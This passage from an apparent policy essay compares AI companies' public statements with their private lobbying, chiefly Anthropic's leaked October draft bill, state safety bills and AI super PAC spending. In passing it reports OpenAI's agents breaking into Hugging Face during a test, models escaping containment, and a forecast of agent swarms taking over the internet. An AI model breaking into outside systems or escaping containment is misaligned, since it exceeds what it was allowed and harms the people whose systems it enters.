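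In May 2023 Altman also told reporters in London that he had "a lot" of criticisms of the Act and that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply, though he later said it had no plans to leave. At that moment, OpenAI's public position on the Act was more hostile than its private white paper.

Leufer's criticism is better, and it doesn't depend on a gap between OpenAI's public and private positions. The white paper described OpenAI's safeguards at length, including a ban on generating images of specific people and work on tools to detect AI-made images, and called the company's approach "industry-leading". Leufer complained that OpenAI tells politicians to regulate it and boasts about its safety measures, but objects as soon as someone proposes making those measures the legal minimum. OpenAI's wish to update systems quickly is a partial answer, because safeguards may be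 harder to change once a regulator has to approve them. But that would be a reason to make the legal minimum flexible rather than to have none.

### What Anthropic had said in June

The Anthropic case is a better test, because the company had published a detailed public position only months before the private text came out.

Anthropic (2026) released its Advanced AI Framework in June. The framework would cover companies that train models using more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, report on their risks every six months, tell the government about serious incidents within 15 days, and hire an independent evaluator to review their risk reports. Anthropic wrote most of this as recommendations. On the hardest question,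 how a government should stop a dangerous model, it listed several options and said policymakers could combine them.

That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also published an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which he complained that AI was moving far faster than political institutions. The essay was less tentative than the framework about blocking models. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he used it to call for an agency modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration.

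On Friday, October 16, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been giving to lawmakers. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the story cited three unnamed people who knew about the effort. Readers didn't have to trust them, because Politico had the text and Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the draft, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* A spokesperson told Politico that the bill represented the framework's proposals and that the company had been advocating for them since June.

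This statement makes the test of timing easy to apply because it shows that Anthropic was still presenting the June framework as its position on the day the draft came out. The company therefore can't say that the framework was out of date.

### The draft, clause by clause

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act. The table adds the June framework and shows the FRONTIER Act as introduced, before Trahan's later change on state law.

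| | Anthropic's framework (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for blocking a model | Significant risk of catastrophic harm, or a missing or inadequate evaluation | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Who blocks it | An agency, directly or through a court | Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, if Commerce asks |
| Outside evaluators | Government publishes standards and explores licensing | Licensed, for the largest developers | Register with Commerce and certify themselves |
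| State law | Yields only to a federal law at least as strong as the framework | No new state duties on disclosure, audits or incident reports | Yields on the same three subjects, and states can't suspend models |
| Internal use of a model | Companies report on it | Secretary can halt it | Judge can halt it |
| Security | Security program and regular penetration tests | Weaker than the draft, according to Hashim | Good provisions, according to Hashim |

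**Harm threshold.** The press paid most attention to the threshold, which is one of the least revealing parts of the draft because Anthropic had already made its position public. Under the draft, the government could block a model only over an imminent risk of catastrophe, measured by the same casualty and damage figures as in the FRONTIER Act. Mother Jones objected that a model likely to kill only a few people could not be blocked. The threshold may well be too high, but California's SB 53 uses the same figures, and Anthropic had recommended California's definition in June.

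The word "imminent" matters more. Under the framework, an agency could act if a company's own risk assessment or its evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could also act if the company had skipped a required report, hired an unqualified evaluator, or given the evaluator too little time or access. Imminent danger was needed only to speed up a lawsuit or to allow emergency measures before a court had ruled. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, relaying Politico's account, reports that the October draft made imminent danger the only ground for blocking a model. The government could no longer block a model on the ground that its developer had shut out the evaluator.

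The change looks odd next to Amodei's forecast. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that in six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet. A judge might reasonably decide that a danger six months away isn't imminent. The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness, so Anthropic didn't invent it, but it did add it to its own proposal.

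Under the draft, the Commerce Department couldn't block a model itself and would have to petition a judge of the federal district court in Washington. Anthropic had chosen the most cautious of the options in its public framework, which listed this arrangement under the heading "Court enforcement". Readers who remembered the comparison with the FAA could still fairly feel misled, since an agency that has to sue before it can block anything is much weaker.

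The menu did not include the instructions to the judge. Hashim reports that Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, separate from whatever an evaluator had found, and that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, noticed that the judge is not told to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. In June, an evaluator's finding of significant risk was enough for an agency to seek a remedy, but by October Commerce would have to prove the danger independently.

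Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the critics that weekend in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. He said Anthropic wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace or chemical hazards, and to guard a substantial power against abuse. He conceded that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used when it's needed". Mowshowitz thought the comparison was wrong because workplace and chemical hazards are ordinary dangers, where it makes sense to weigh harms against benefits, while a mistake with advanced AI might be impossible to undo. He wants the government to take a model down before arguing about it.

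One part of the draft seems to conflict with Cimino's account. As Politico reported it, the text would forbid any other department, agency or officer to suspend a model, but Cimino said it wouldn't replace the government's national security authorities or its export controls. In June, the government had used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models for nearly three weeks. If the ban covers such orders, Anthropic was asking Congress to outlaw what the government had just done to it, but if Cimino is right, the government would keep that power.

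The draft requires outside evaluators but lets them certify themselves. Companies can pay them directly as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. An evaluator who finds an imminent risk must tell Commerce within 72 hours. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, expected evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point."

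Anthropic had warned in its June framework about "evaluator shopping", in which companies seek out the least demanding evaluator. The framework suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign good ones to companies at random, and that government publish standards for evaluators. The October draft had no such standards and, according to Hashim, would never let Commerce set any. Cimino said that Anthropic was still thinking about how to prevent evaluator shopping. That is a weak explanation for leaving out remedies the company had published four months earlier, although the framework presented them only as things a government "could" do.

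The draft also left out the embedded evaluators described in the September essay, although Amodei had called on governments to require them at every frontier company. Cimino's explanation for this omission is better. He said some ideas in the essay were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into law.

**State law.** CNA's story set the draft's override of state laws beside a sentence from the June framework: "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate." That sentence alone is weak evidence, because Anthropic was proposing a federal law. The framework also named the functions that Congress might take over from the states, including testing for catastrophic risk and closely related reporting. The October draft covers much the same subjects.

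Anthropic wrote in its framework that Congress should override state law only with a federal regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, argued that the draft falls short of the framework and so, by Anthropic's own rule, shouldn't override state law. He seems to be right, because the framework includes standards for evaluators and the draft doesn't.

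The draft also goes beyond the subjects Anthropic had listed. According to Hashim and Calvin, it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act has no such provision. Calvin concluded that the bill would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model. thezvi reported that eight states were already asking a court to stop OpenAI from testing advanced models until it had adequate safeguards. Cimino answered that the draft keeps state common law on liability, but that law mostly concerns who pays after harm occurs, and Calvin was talking about preventing it.

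**Internal use and security.** The draft is stronger than the framework on internal use. It would let a judge halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model, whereas the framework's remedies applied to deployment. Mowshowitz, who disliked nearly everything else, called this "a big improvement". Companies would also have to report when a model breaks containment and gets into outside systems. Cimino said Anthropic added this requirement after the summer's incidents. In the best known of these, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The draft's security provisions largely follow the framework's, and Hashim thinks they improve on FRONTIER's.

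### Five readings of one draft

The critics agreed that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act but drew different conclusions. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, called it "astonishingly bad". Calvin was "viscerally angry" and thought passing it would leave people less protected than they are under existing law. Hashim thought Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns. Mowshowitz wrote in thezvi that Anthropic seemed to fear a government enforcing rules against the company more than one that couldn't enforce rules against anybody. He said he hadn't had time to read the bill, so he based his first verdict largely on other people's reading of it.

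Bullock had read it and called it "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill", more than other frontier labs had offered. He thought its worst weaknesses were that it gave the government almost no power to make rules and limited its power to order emergency shutdowns. But he pointed out that those two powers would be the easiest for a president who disliked a company to abuse. He liked the provisions that give auditors better access to information and an ongoing role. After reading Calvin's comments, he added that it was "kind of wild" for the government not to license auditors.

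Bullock's explanation deserves weight because Anthropic had reason to fear the Trump administration, which had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend models in June. That is a good reason to want a judge to hold the shutdown power. The fear can also explain part of the evaluator clause, since an administration that licenses auditors can refuse to license the good ones.

Worry about an erratic president can't explain the limits on the states. California's courts don't answer to the White House, so a company with that worry should be glad that somebody else can act when the president won't. Those limits look more like an ordinary wish for fewer regulators. Cimino gave a different reason for including any override of state law, saying that some members of Congress won't vote for an AI bill without one. He may be right, but Obernolte, a Republican, had already put his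 name to a bill with a narrower override, so the need for votes doesn't explain why Anthropic asked for a broader one.

The usual complaint about Anthropic is the opposite one, from critics such as David Sacks who think alarm about AI has too much influence on policy. The draft gives little support to the related charge that companies use the alarm to win strict rules against their rivals, since it was less strict than the framework on most points, and for all companies. Large companies would still gain from replacing several state laws with one federal law, but almost any preemption bill would give them that benefit.

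Focusing this much on one company is somewhat unfair. Anthropic put what it wanted in legal language, so people could check its requests against the framework line by line. A rival that only tells Senate staff it "supports sensible safeguards" can't fail that test, because it hasn't said anything specific enough to check.

### Which statement to measure against

Whether the draft shows a gap, and how large, depends on what it is compared with. Compared with the June framework, the gap is moderate. The threshold, the use of courts, the security rules and most of the reporting duties match what Anthropic had published. Three things don't match and fail the test of substance: the narrower grounds for blocking, the missing standards for evaluators, and the override of state law without the strong federal regime that was supposed to justify it.

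The gap on blocking is much larger when the comparison is with Amodei's June essay. He wrote there that an agency should be able to stop a model as the FAA can ground a plane, but his lobbyists gave Congress a bill in which the agency has to persuade a judge. The essay and the framework were both published that month. Most people who heard about either probably heard the FAA comparison.

The gap on evaluators looks even larger if the draft is compared with the September essay, but that comparison is less fair. Cimino's team was already circulating the draft around the time the essay came out, and a company needs weeks to turn a new idea into statutory language.

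Anthropic's draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the baseline critics used most, so Anthropic asked Congress for less than two of its members had already proposed. That is a serious criticism, because Anthropic's chief executive was then warning of catastrophe within a year. But Anthropic didn't write the Act, so the difference would show a contradiction between its public and private positions only if it had publicly endorsed the parts that its draft left out.

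The fairest public position to compare with a company's private text is probably the one the company itself cites, because it can't then object to the choice. But this rule lets a company publish a bold essay for the public and a flexible list of policy options for lawyers, then cite the list when someone reads its bill. The list deserves less credit as a public position if hardly anyone outside Washington has heard of it.

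Cimino's main defense was that the draft "doesn't include everything we would ultimately like to see passed into law". This is the compromise explanation, and Mowshowitz partly accepted it. He wrote that everyone understands that a company circulating a bill is showing what it asks for, and that its ideal law may be stronger. But people usually open by asking for more than they expect to get. Anthropic's opening proposal was weaker than a bill that had sponsors from both parties, and Anthropic then told Politico that its draft represented the framework.

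### What happened after the leak

Cimino promised changes within days. He said Anthropic would rewrite the preemption language to make clearer that states could set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He also said it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds", and that proposals on evaluators and incident reporting would follow.

Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the November elections and will take over in January. On November 19 Trahan came out for floor preemption, but she hadn't released the full text by the end of the month, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted.

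On November 30 Amodei took the same position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which offered "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation" with five principles. In the part on state law, which appears in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he wrote that any federal bill "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the federal law shouldn't protect a company from being sued.

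The essay also departs from the October draft in other ways. According to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), government agencies, or organizations they license, would test the models. The government could block internal training as well as release, through a "defined administrative process", which sounds more like an agency's decision than a lawsuit. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) adds that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Representative Greg Casar, whose bill would ban superintelligent systems, replied that slowing down wasn't enough.

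The timing offers a cynical explanation for the change. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, pointed out that the essay appeared just as Democrats prepared to take control. Most of them had resisted overriding state law, so by late November a company gave up little by agreeing with them. But Cimino had promised to soften the preemption language before anyone voted, which suggests that the criticism also had some effect.

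Anthropic's record on preemption is also more consistent than the leak alone would suggest. Albergotti reported in May 2025 that the company was privately lobbying against preemption. That fits the November essay, in which Amodei says that he "publicly fought against" that year's attempt, which offered no federal rules in exchange. If his account is right, Anthropic's public and private positions matched in 2025. Cimino likewise says that since 2024 Anthropic has accepted preemption only in return for a very strong federal standard. If Cimino is right, the October draft kept to that principle but misjudged how strong the standard had to be.

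Amodei's qualifiers, "primarily" a floor and "most areas", could still allow an override of state rules on audits or incident reports, the subjects in dispute in October. Only bill text would settle this, and no revised draft from Anthropic seems to have become public by the start of December. If congressional offices have received one that matches the essay, Anthropic changed its mind after October, and the essay isn't evidence that it says one thing and lobbies for another. If they are still working from the October draft, the gap between Anthropic's public position and its lobbying is wider now than when Politico published that draft.

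## What can be seen without a leak: bill letters, trade groups and political spending

Leaks are rare, but some of what AI companies do to influence legislation is public. They write to lawmakers about particular bills, and some of those letters are published. They belong to associations that take positions on the same bills, and their executives give money to political groups that have to report many of their donors. Some of the hostility that insiders describe as private may already be in these records. If a company has openly fought a bill, a lobbyist who attacks that bill in a closed meeting isn't revealing a hidden position.

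### Six companies and four state bills

California's SB 1047 (2024) would have required developers of advanced models to submit safety plans and made them liable for catastrophic harm, according to *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’* (Nemitz, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act is similar. The version of the Massachusetts bill that the state Senate passed in July 2026 would require an independent review of catastrophic risk at least every 120 days, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026).

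Most of the large developers accept, in general terms, that the danger is real. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all asked for regulation. Microsoft has published a framework for managing the risks of its most advanced models. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has warned about AI for more than a decade. Meta has committed to less. In 2025 it refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, while the other five companies signed at least the safety chapter. In September 2026, though, Mark Zuckerberg signed a voluntary White House pact on AI safeguards.

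The companies differed much more on actual bills. In the table, "no clear position" means that the company issued no well-known letter or statement in its own name.

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Massachusetts Senate bill (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |
| Anthropic | "Support if Amended", then mildly favorable | Endorsed | Supported |
| Google | "Oppose Unless Amended" | No clear position | Opposed |
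| Meta | Registered "Concerns" | Called it a step in the right direction after it passed | No clear position |
| Microsoft | No clear position | No clear position | No clear position |
| xAI | Musk endorsed it | No clear position | No clear position |

OpenAI's objections have mostly been about who should regulate. In 2024 it said that this was the federal government's job and that SB 1047 created an uncertain legal environment, according to a Reuters story carried by ThePrint. That fits Sam Altman's 2023 testimony, in which he asked for a federal agency. The objection is weaker when a company also supports federal preemption of state laws before Congress has comparable rules ready, as OpenAI and Meta both did in 2025. Anthropic (2025) also said it would rather have federal rules, but it endorsed SB 53 because "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington."

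Google and Meta wrote to Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, with their concerns about the bill. Meta told him that it threatened to make California unfavorable to AI development. A company could make this argument about the state's economy regardless of what it thought about catastrophic risk.

Anthropic's letters on SB 1047 are harder to classify. It first offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* lists changes Anthropic sought that summer, including dropping a proposed state office for frontier models and removing penalties for violations that had caused neither harm nor an imminent risk. Wiener then changed the bill substantially, partly in response to Anthropic. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the revised bill had adopted many of its amendments but left out many others, and that the bill's benefits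 now "likely outweigh its costs," though it said it wasn't certain.

The letter is compatible with a veto, though some readers took it as an endorsement. A governor might reasonably reject a bill that is only slightly better than nothing and wait for a better one. Anthropic had put its doubts in writing, so an official who heard an Anthropic lobbyist complain about SB 1047 that month would have learned little new.

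The Massachusetts Senate's version of the bill would have outside evaluators judge for themselves how dangerous a model is. OpenAI objects and wants the state to copy Illinois, where an auditor checks once a year that a company is following its own safety plan. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts review to taking the engine apart. OpenAI also warned that the reviews would slow the release of models that help defend against cyberattacks. The state couldn't use the findings to halt development, so any delay would have to come from the review itself or from a company's reluctance to release a model after a bad result was published.

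Anthropic called the same proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country." Google sided with OpenAI, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, which relays a report in The Information and gives no reason for Google's opposition.

Nemitz thinks OpenAI's record on bills shows that its public proposals are empty. He points out that an OpenAI policy paper of April 2026 called for "auditing regimes" and "incident reporting", although the company had fought SB 1047. That comparison fails because the two are nearly two years apart. The Massachusetts bill is a closer match, since OpenAI objected to it only four months after the paper. Even so, OpenAI can defend its consistency, but only because its proposal was so vague that an "auditing regime" could mean either an annual check of paperwork or an independent judgment of danger.

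The table omits New York's RAISE Act because much of the recorded opposition came from trade associations. Jack Clark, who led policy at Anthropic, publicly criticized the bill in 2025, so Anthropic hasn't backed every safety bill. By May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both testifying in favor of Illinois's SB 315, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026).

A company that says nothing publicly about a bill can't visibly contradict itself, so the lack of opposition in Microsoft's row of the table doesn't show what its lobbyists asked for. Musk's endorsement of SB 1047 is real evidence about him because he was going against most of the industry, but it is two years old and doesn't show what xAI wanted from the later bills.

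### A changed mind or a change of tactics

In a LinkedIn post on August 21, 2026, OpenAI's global affairs team asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had lobbied against a year before. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, the company wanted the law to require monitoring of new models during training and testing, to catch incidents such as a model breaking into a computer system. It also asked for stronger security requirements throughout development.

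OpenAI had an obvious reason to reconsider, because its models had attacked Hugging Face a month earlier, before any public release. SB 53 relied on published plans and incident reports, and the attack was a good argument that these weren't enough. But the attack also gave OpenAI a reason to look responsible to regulators and investors, so it would have made the request more likely whether or not anyone at the company had changed their mind.

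How much a proposed law would burden the company is a better guide, although here it points both ways. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." Asking for a legal duty to keep bearing that burden is more convincing than asking for something that would not burden the company. But a company that already bears it benefits when the law makes its rivals do the same. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Fortune that the rules could become a "moat" around established firms, though he also thought the protections might be needed. His worry about small developers depends on the rules eventually reaching them, because SB 53's safety-plan duties apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue.

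A company that has really changed its mind should be able to say what was wrong with its old argument. In 2025 OpenAI warned Newsom about the cost of compliance: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." That was not a strong objection to the law as it passed, because the law spares small firms most of the burden. In Quiroz-Gutierrez's account of the new request, OpenAI doesn't withdraw the objection or explain why it no longer applies.

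That same August, OpenAI wrote to Massachusetts lawmakers that "fragmented oversight" around the country would be an "unhappy result". But if California added monitoring rules that New York and Illinois lack, oversight would become more fragmented. OpenAI could answer that it wants California to set a new standard for everyone. Another explanation, which fits both requests at least as well, is that OpenAI accepts duties that its own staff would carry out but resists letting outsiders decide how dangerous its models are. If so, OpenAI has changed its position, but by less than it appears.

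OpenAI risked little by making the request when lawmakers had only ten days to act on it. California's constitution bars the legislature from passing most bills after August 31 of an even-numbered year. OpenAI's position will be easier to judge when a bill includes its monitoring rules and the company has to choose between supporting the text and asking for amendments.

Anthropic's position has changed too. When it endorsed SB 53, it praised the bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts", which is harsher than anything in the quoted part of its 2024 letter. A year later it supported compulsory outside reviews every 120 days. Critics who call OpenAI's change tactical should ask whether Anthropic's was too. In Anthropic's favor, its 2025 endorsement had already named areas where the law should go further, including more detail about safety tests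 and a power for regulators to update the rules, so its later support for stricter bills was consistent with what it had said before. However, Charlie Bullock found that Anthropic's leaked draft bill of October 2026 gave the federal government almost no rule-making power, which is hard to square with that part of the endorsement.

### What trade associations reveal about their members

A trade association can oppose a bill while most of its members say nothing. Suppose Halden, the invented company from earlier sections, is one of an association's 60 members. Three members dislike an audit bill and help the staff write a letter against it. Most of the others sell products the bill doesn't affect, so they don't object to the letter. Halden may have helped write the letter, argued against sending it, or never read it. The public sees the same letter in each case, and Halden can truthfully tell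 a reporter that it has taken no public position.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported Illinois's SB 315, while Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and Apple, opposed it. The group's chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, told Wired that the bill would force companies to open sensitive systems to untested auditors, with "all liability and no standards", according to an article reposted on SoylentNews. Google could benefit from that argument without making it. But nothing in the statement shows that Google asked for it, and Apple, which isn't known for building the most powerful models, is also a member.

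The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents Google, Meta and Amazon among others, opposed New York's RAISE Act. So did Tech:NYC, whose members include those three and Microsoft. This overlap makes it more likely that at least one of the large members wanted the bill stopped, but doesn't show which one.

Trade group membership can also be a misleading guide to a company's own position. A company may join for help with taxes, immigration or government contracts and tolerate the group's other positions. Anthropic joined TechNet in 2024, while TechNet was opposing SB 1047, but Anthropic's own letter to Newsom was mildly favorable to the bill. TechNet has also supported overriding state AI laws, and Anthropic lobbied against overriding them in 2025. The membership still deserves criticism, because Anthropic's dues helped pay for lobbying that it says it disagreed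 with.

Other evidence can make a company's membership in a trade group a better guide to its views. Google's reported opposition to outside reviews in Massachusetts resembles what Chamber of Progress said about audits in Illinois, which makes it more plausible that the association was expressing Google's view in Illinois. Sometimes a company and an association push for the same wording. Nemitz cites an investigation by several news organizations that found Microsoft and the trade group DigitalEurope had secured a secrecy clause in EU rules on data centers. The final text differed from the industry's proposal by only a couple of words. That case is about energy use and has no bearing on Microsoft's view of catastrophic risk, but it shows the kind of evidence that ties a member to an association's request.

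Associations, like companies, mix general support for regulation with opposition to the bill at hand. The day after Anthropic's letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) told Newsom that government had "an important and appropriate role" in regulating AI, but asked him to veto SB 1047 as premature. Opponents of such bills also often raise concerns about startups, even when the bills exempt them. In Illinois, Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for startups with few lawyers, although the bill covered only developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

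### Leading the Future and OpenAI's president

In the 2026 elections, much of the AI money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest AI network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook in place of state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm has invested in OpenAI, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna also gave $25 million.

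Reported fundraising totals differ. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the network said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee's federal filing showed $50.3 million. Some of the difference may have gone to affiliates, including a nonprofit arm that doesn't have to name its donors. Gold's *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs* (February 2026) put the combined gifts of Brockman and several OpenAI investors at more than $100 million, a figure that can't be confirmed from the main committee's filing alone. Spending is easier to establish. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives at least $54 million for the whole campaign, and Stan reports that just over $20 million was left.

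The network's biggest fight was against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act sponsor, who was running for Congress. The network, partly funded by OpenAI's president, spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary, and he lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Weeks before the primary, while the network was attacking Bores, OpenAI testified in Illinois for a stricter version of his law.

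If Brockman was acting for OpenAI, this would be one of the clearest gaps on record, but the company says he wasn't. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on June 1, OpenAI said that it had given nothing to super PACs or candidates and that Brockman's support was personal. It also said that it doesn't direct Leading the Future or have visibility into its operations, and that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views." Chris Lehane, its policy chief, had told staff in February that OpenAI would stay out of such groups, and told CNN that it wanted to keep control of its political spending.

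None of the donation records contradicts that statement. A company can't stop its president from giving away his own money, and the investors have stakes in many other AI companies that state laws might affect. But because he is the company's president, legislators who see him fund attacks on a bill's author may reasonably draw conclusions about OpenAI, and OpenAI benefits if they become more cautious, whether or not it wanted the attacks. The donations fail the test of authority unless other evidence, such as a message about strategy between OpenAI's policy staff and the network, connects them to the company.

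Many OpenAI employees objected to the gifts after the Bores race, evidently because they thought the gifts reflected on the company, and Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million. He wrote in an internal message that the group "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become a distraction, according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* (2026). He didn't say in the quoted passages that he had come to disagree with the group's aims. His withdrawal shows that staff can make a position hard for an executive to maintain, but not that OpenAI changed its policy.

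The network's spending is also a poor predictor of what its candidates will do. Gold (2025) noted in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that one of the network's early ads praised a Texas candidate for "promoting American technology investment" and never mentioned AI directly. The network spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he later came out for state AI rules that its funders opposed.

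Musk spent more than $445 million on the same elections, far more than either AI network. We can't infer xAI's policy from those donations, because money on that scale could have been about taxes, space contracts or almost anything else.

### Anthropic's $40 million

Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, gave corporate money. In February 2026 it donated $20 million to Public First Action, which supports export controls on AI chips and opposes preempting state laws without a strong federal standard (Axios, *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight*, 2026). It gave another $20 million in July (Anthropic, 2026). The donations are good evidence of what Anthropic wanted to be seen supporting, because they were expensive, announced in its own name and aimed at a group with stated goals, but they don't show what its lobbyists were asking for. Anthropic's draft bill that October would have overridden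 state laws in exchange for a weaker federal standard than the one it had demanded in June.

It is less clear whether Anthropic was paying for elections. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) describes the first gift as money for candidates. Anthropic says both gifts were only for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". Public First Action also supports two super PACs, one for each party, and the wider Public First network spent about $15 million trying to help Bores win.

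A restriction like Anthropic's may change less than it seems. Suppose a group has $80 million and plans to split it equally between education and elections. If a donor then gives $40 million for education only, the group can use that gift for all its education work and move the $40 million it had set aside for education to elections. The restriction has an effect only if the group spends more on education than it had planned. No public record shows whether Public First Action did. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported the $80 million total on June 30, before Anthropic's second gift, so Anthropic had supplied at most a quarter of it.

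Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC on the same side, and several Anthropic employees gave $2.15 million in one quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*. If Brockman's donations are treated as OpenAI's, these should be treated as Anthropic's. They are less awkward for the company because they support roughly what it says in public.

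### Meta's committees and their refunds

Meta itself put $45 million into the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million into a committee for California races, according to Freeman (2026), in *Meta Funnels $65M Into California Super PACs to Boost Tech-Friendly Candidates*. Brian Rice, one of Meta's vice presidents of public policy, leads the California committee. Meta later added two more committees, one for each party. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* attributes the effort to Meta's worry about differing state AI rules.

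Meta's spending is solid evidence that it wanted friendlier state governments, but much weaker evidence of its position on catastrophic risk. State legislatures were also considering moratoriums on data centers, which Meta builds, and a candidate who opposes a moratorium might still support incident reports and safety plans. Meta spoke favorably of SB 53 after it passed, and its spending would contradict those comments only if the committees had worked to repeal or weaken that law.

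In October 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta had taken back $25 million of the $65 million. The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026) relays the details: the American Technology Excellence Project returned $22 million in July and August, and the California committee returned $3 million in August. A spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and declined to explain them. Meta may have decided that AI money was hurting the candidates it backed, or it may have given the committees more than they could use. The American Technology Excellence Project had spent only about $329,000 of its $45 million by the end of 2025. Either explanation could be true without Meta having changed its mind about regulation, and the committees kept $40 million.

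## What opened records showed in tobacco, oil and other industries

Judging a claim that an AI company lobbies against its own public position requires a rough idea of how often such suspicions prove true. The best evidence comes from companies whose private records later became public. Lawsuits, leaks and an undercover recording have exposed tobacco and oil companies and shown that critics were right about a lot. But most of those records concern what a company knew about a danger rather than which laws it wanted, and people sought them because they already suspected something.

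### Tobacco companies and nicotine

In April 1994 the heads of seven American tobacco companies told a House subcommittee under oath that they didn't believe nicotine was addictive. One of them ran Brown & Williamson. In 1963 that company's general counsel, Addison Yeaman, had written that it was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". The memo became public in the mid-1990s, among thousands of pages that a paralegal had secretly copied. Lawsuits by American states then forced the industry to release millions more pages.

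The two statements are 31 years apart, but the test of timing should be looser for facts than for policies. A company can stop wanting a law for many reasons, but it needs new evidence to stop believing that a drug is addictive. The new evidence strengthened the case that nicotine was addictive, and the US Surgeon General reached that conclusion in 1988. Other documents covered the years between the two statements. In 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the major companies had known for decades that nicotine was addictive and had denied it in public.

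The archives are less useful for judging whether companies lobby for different laws than they support in public, because the tobacco companies openly opposed regulation for most of this period.

### Exxon's science and Mobil's advertisements

In the oil industry, *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) systematically compared 187 documents from Exxon, Mobil and the company they formed by merging in 1999. The set consisted of 32 internal documents, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 47 other publications and 36 "advertorials", paid columns that the companies ran on the opinion page of the New York Times.

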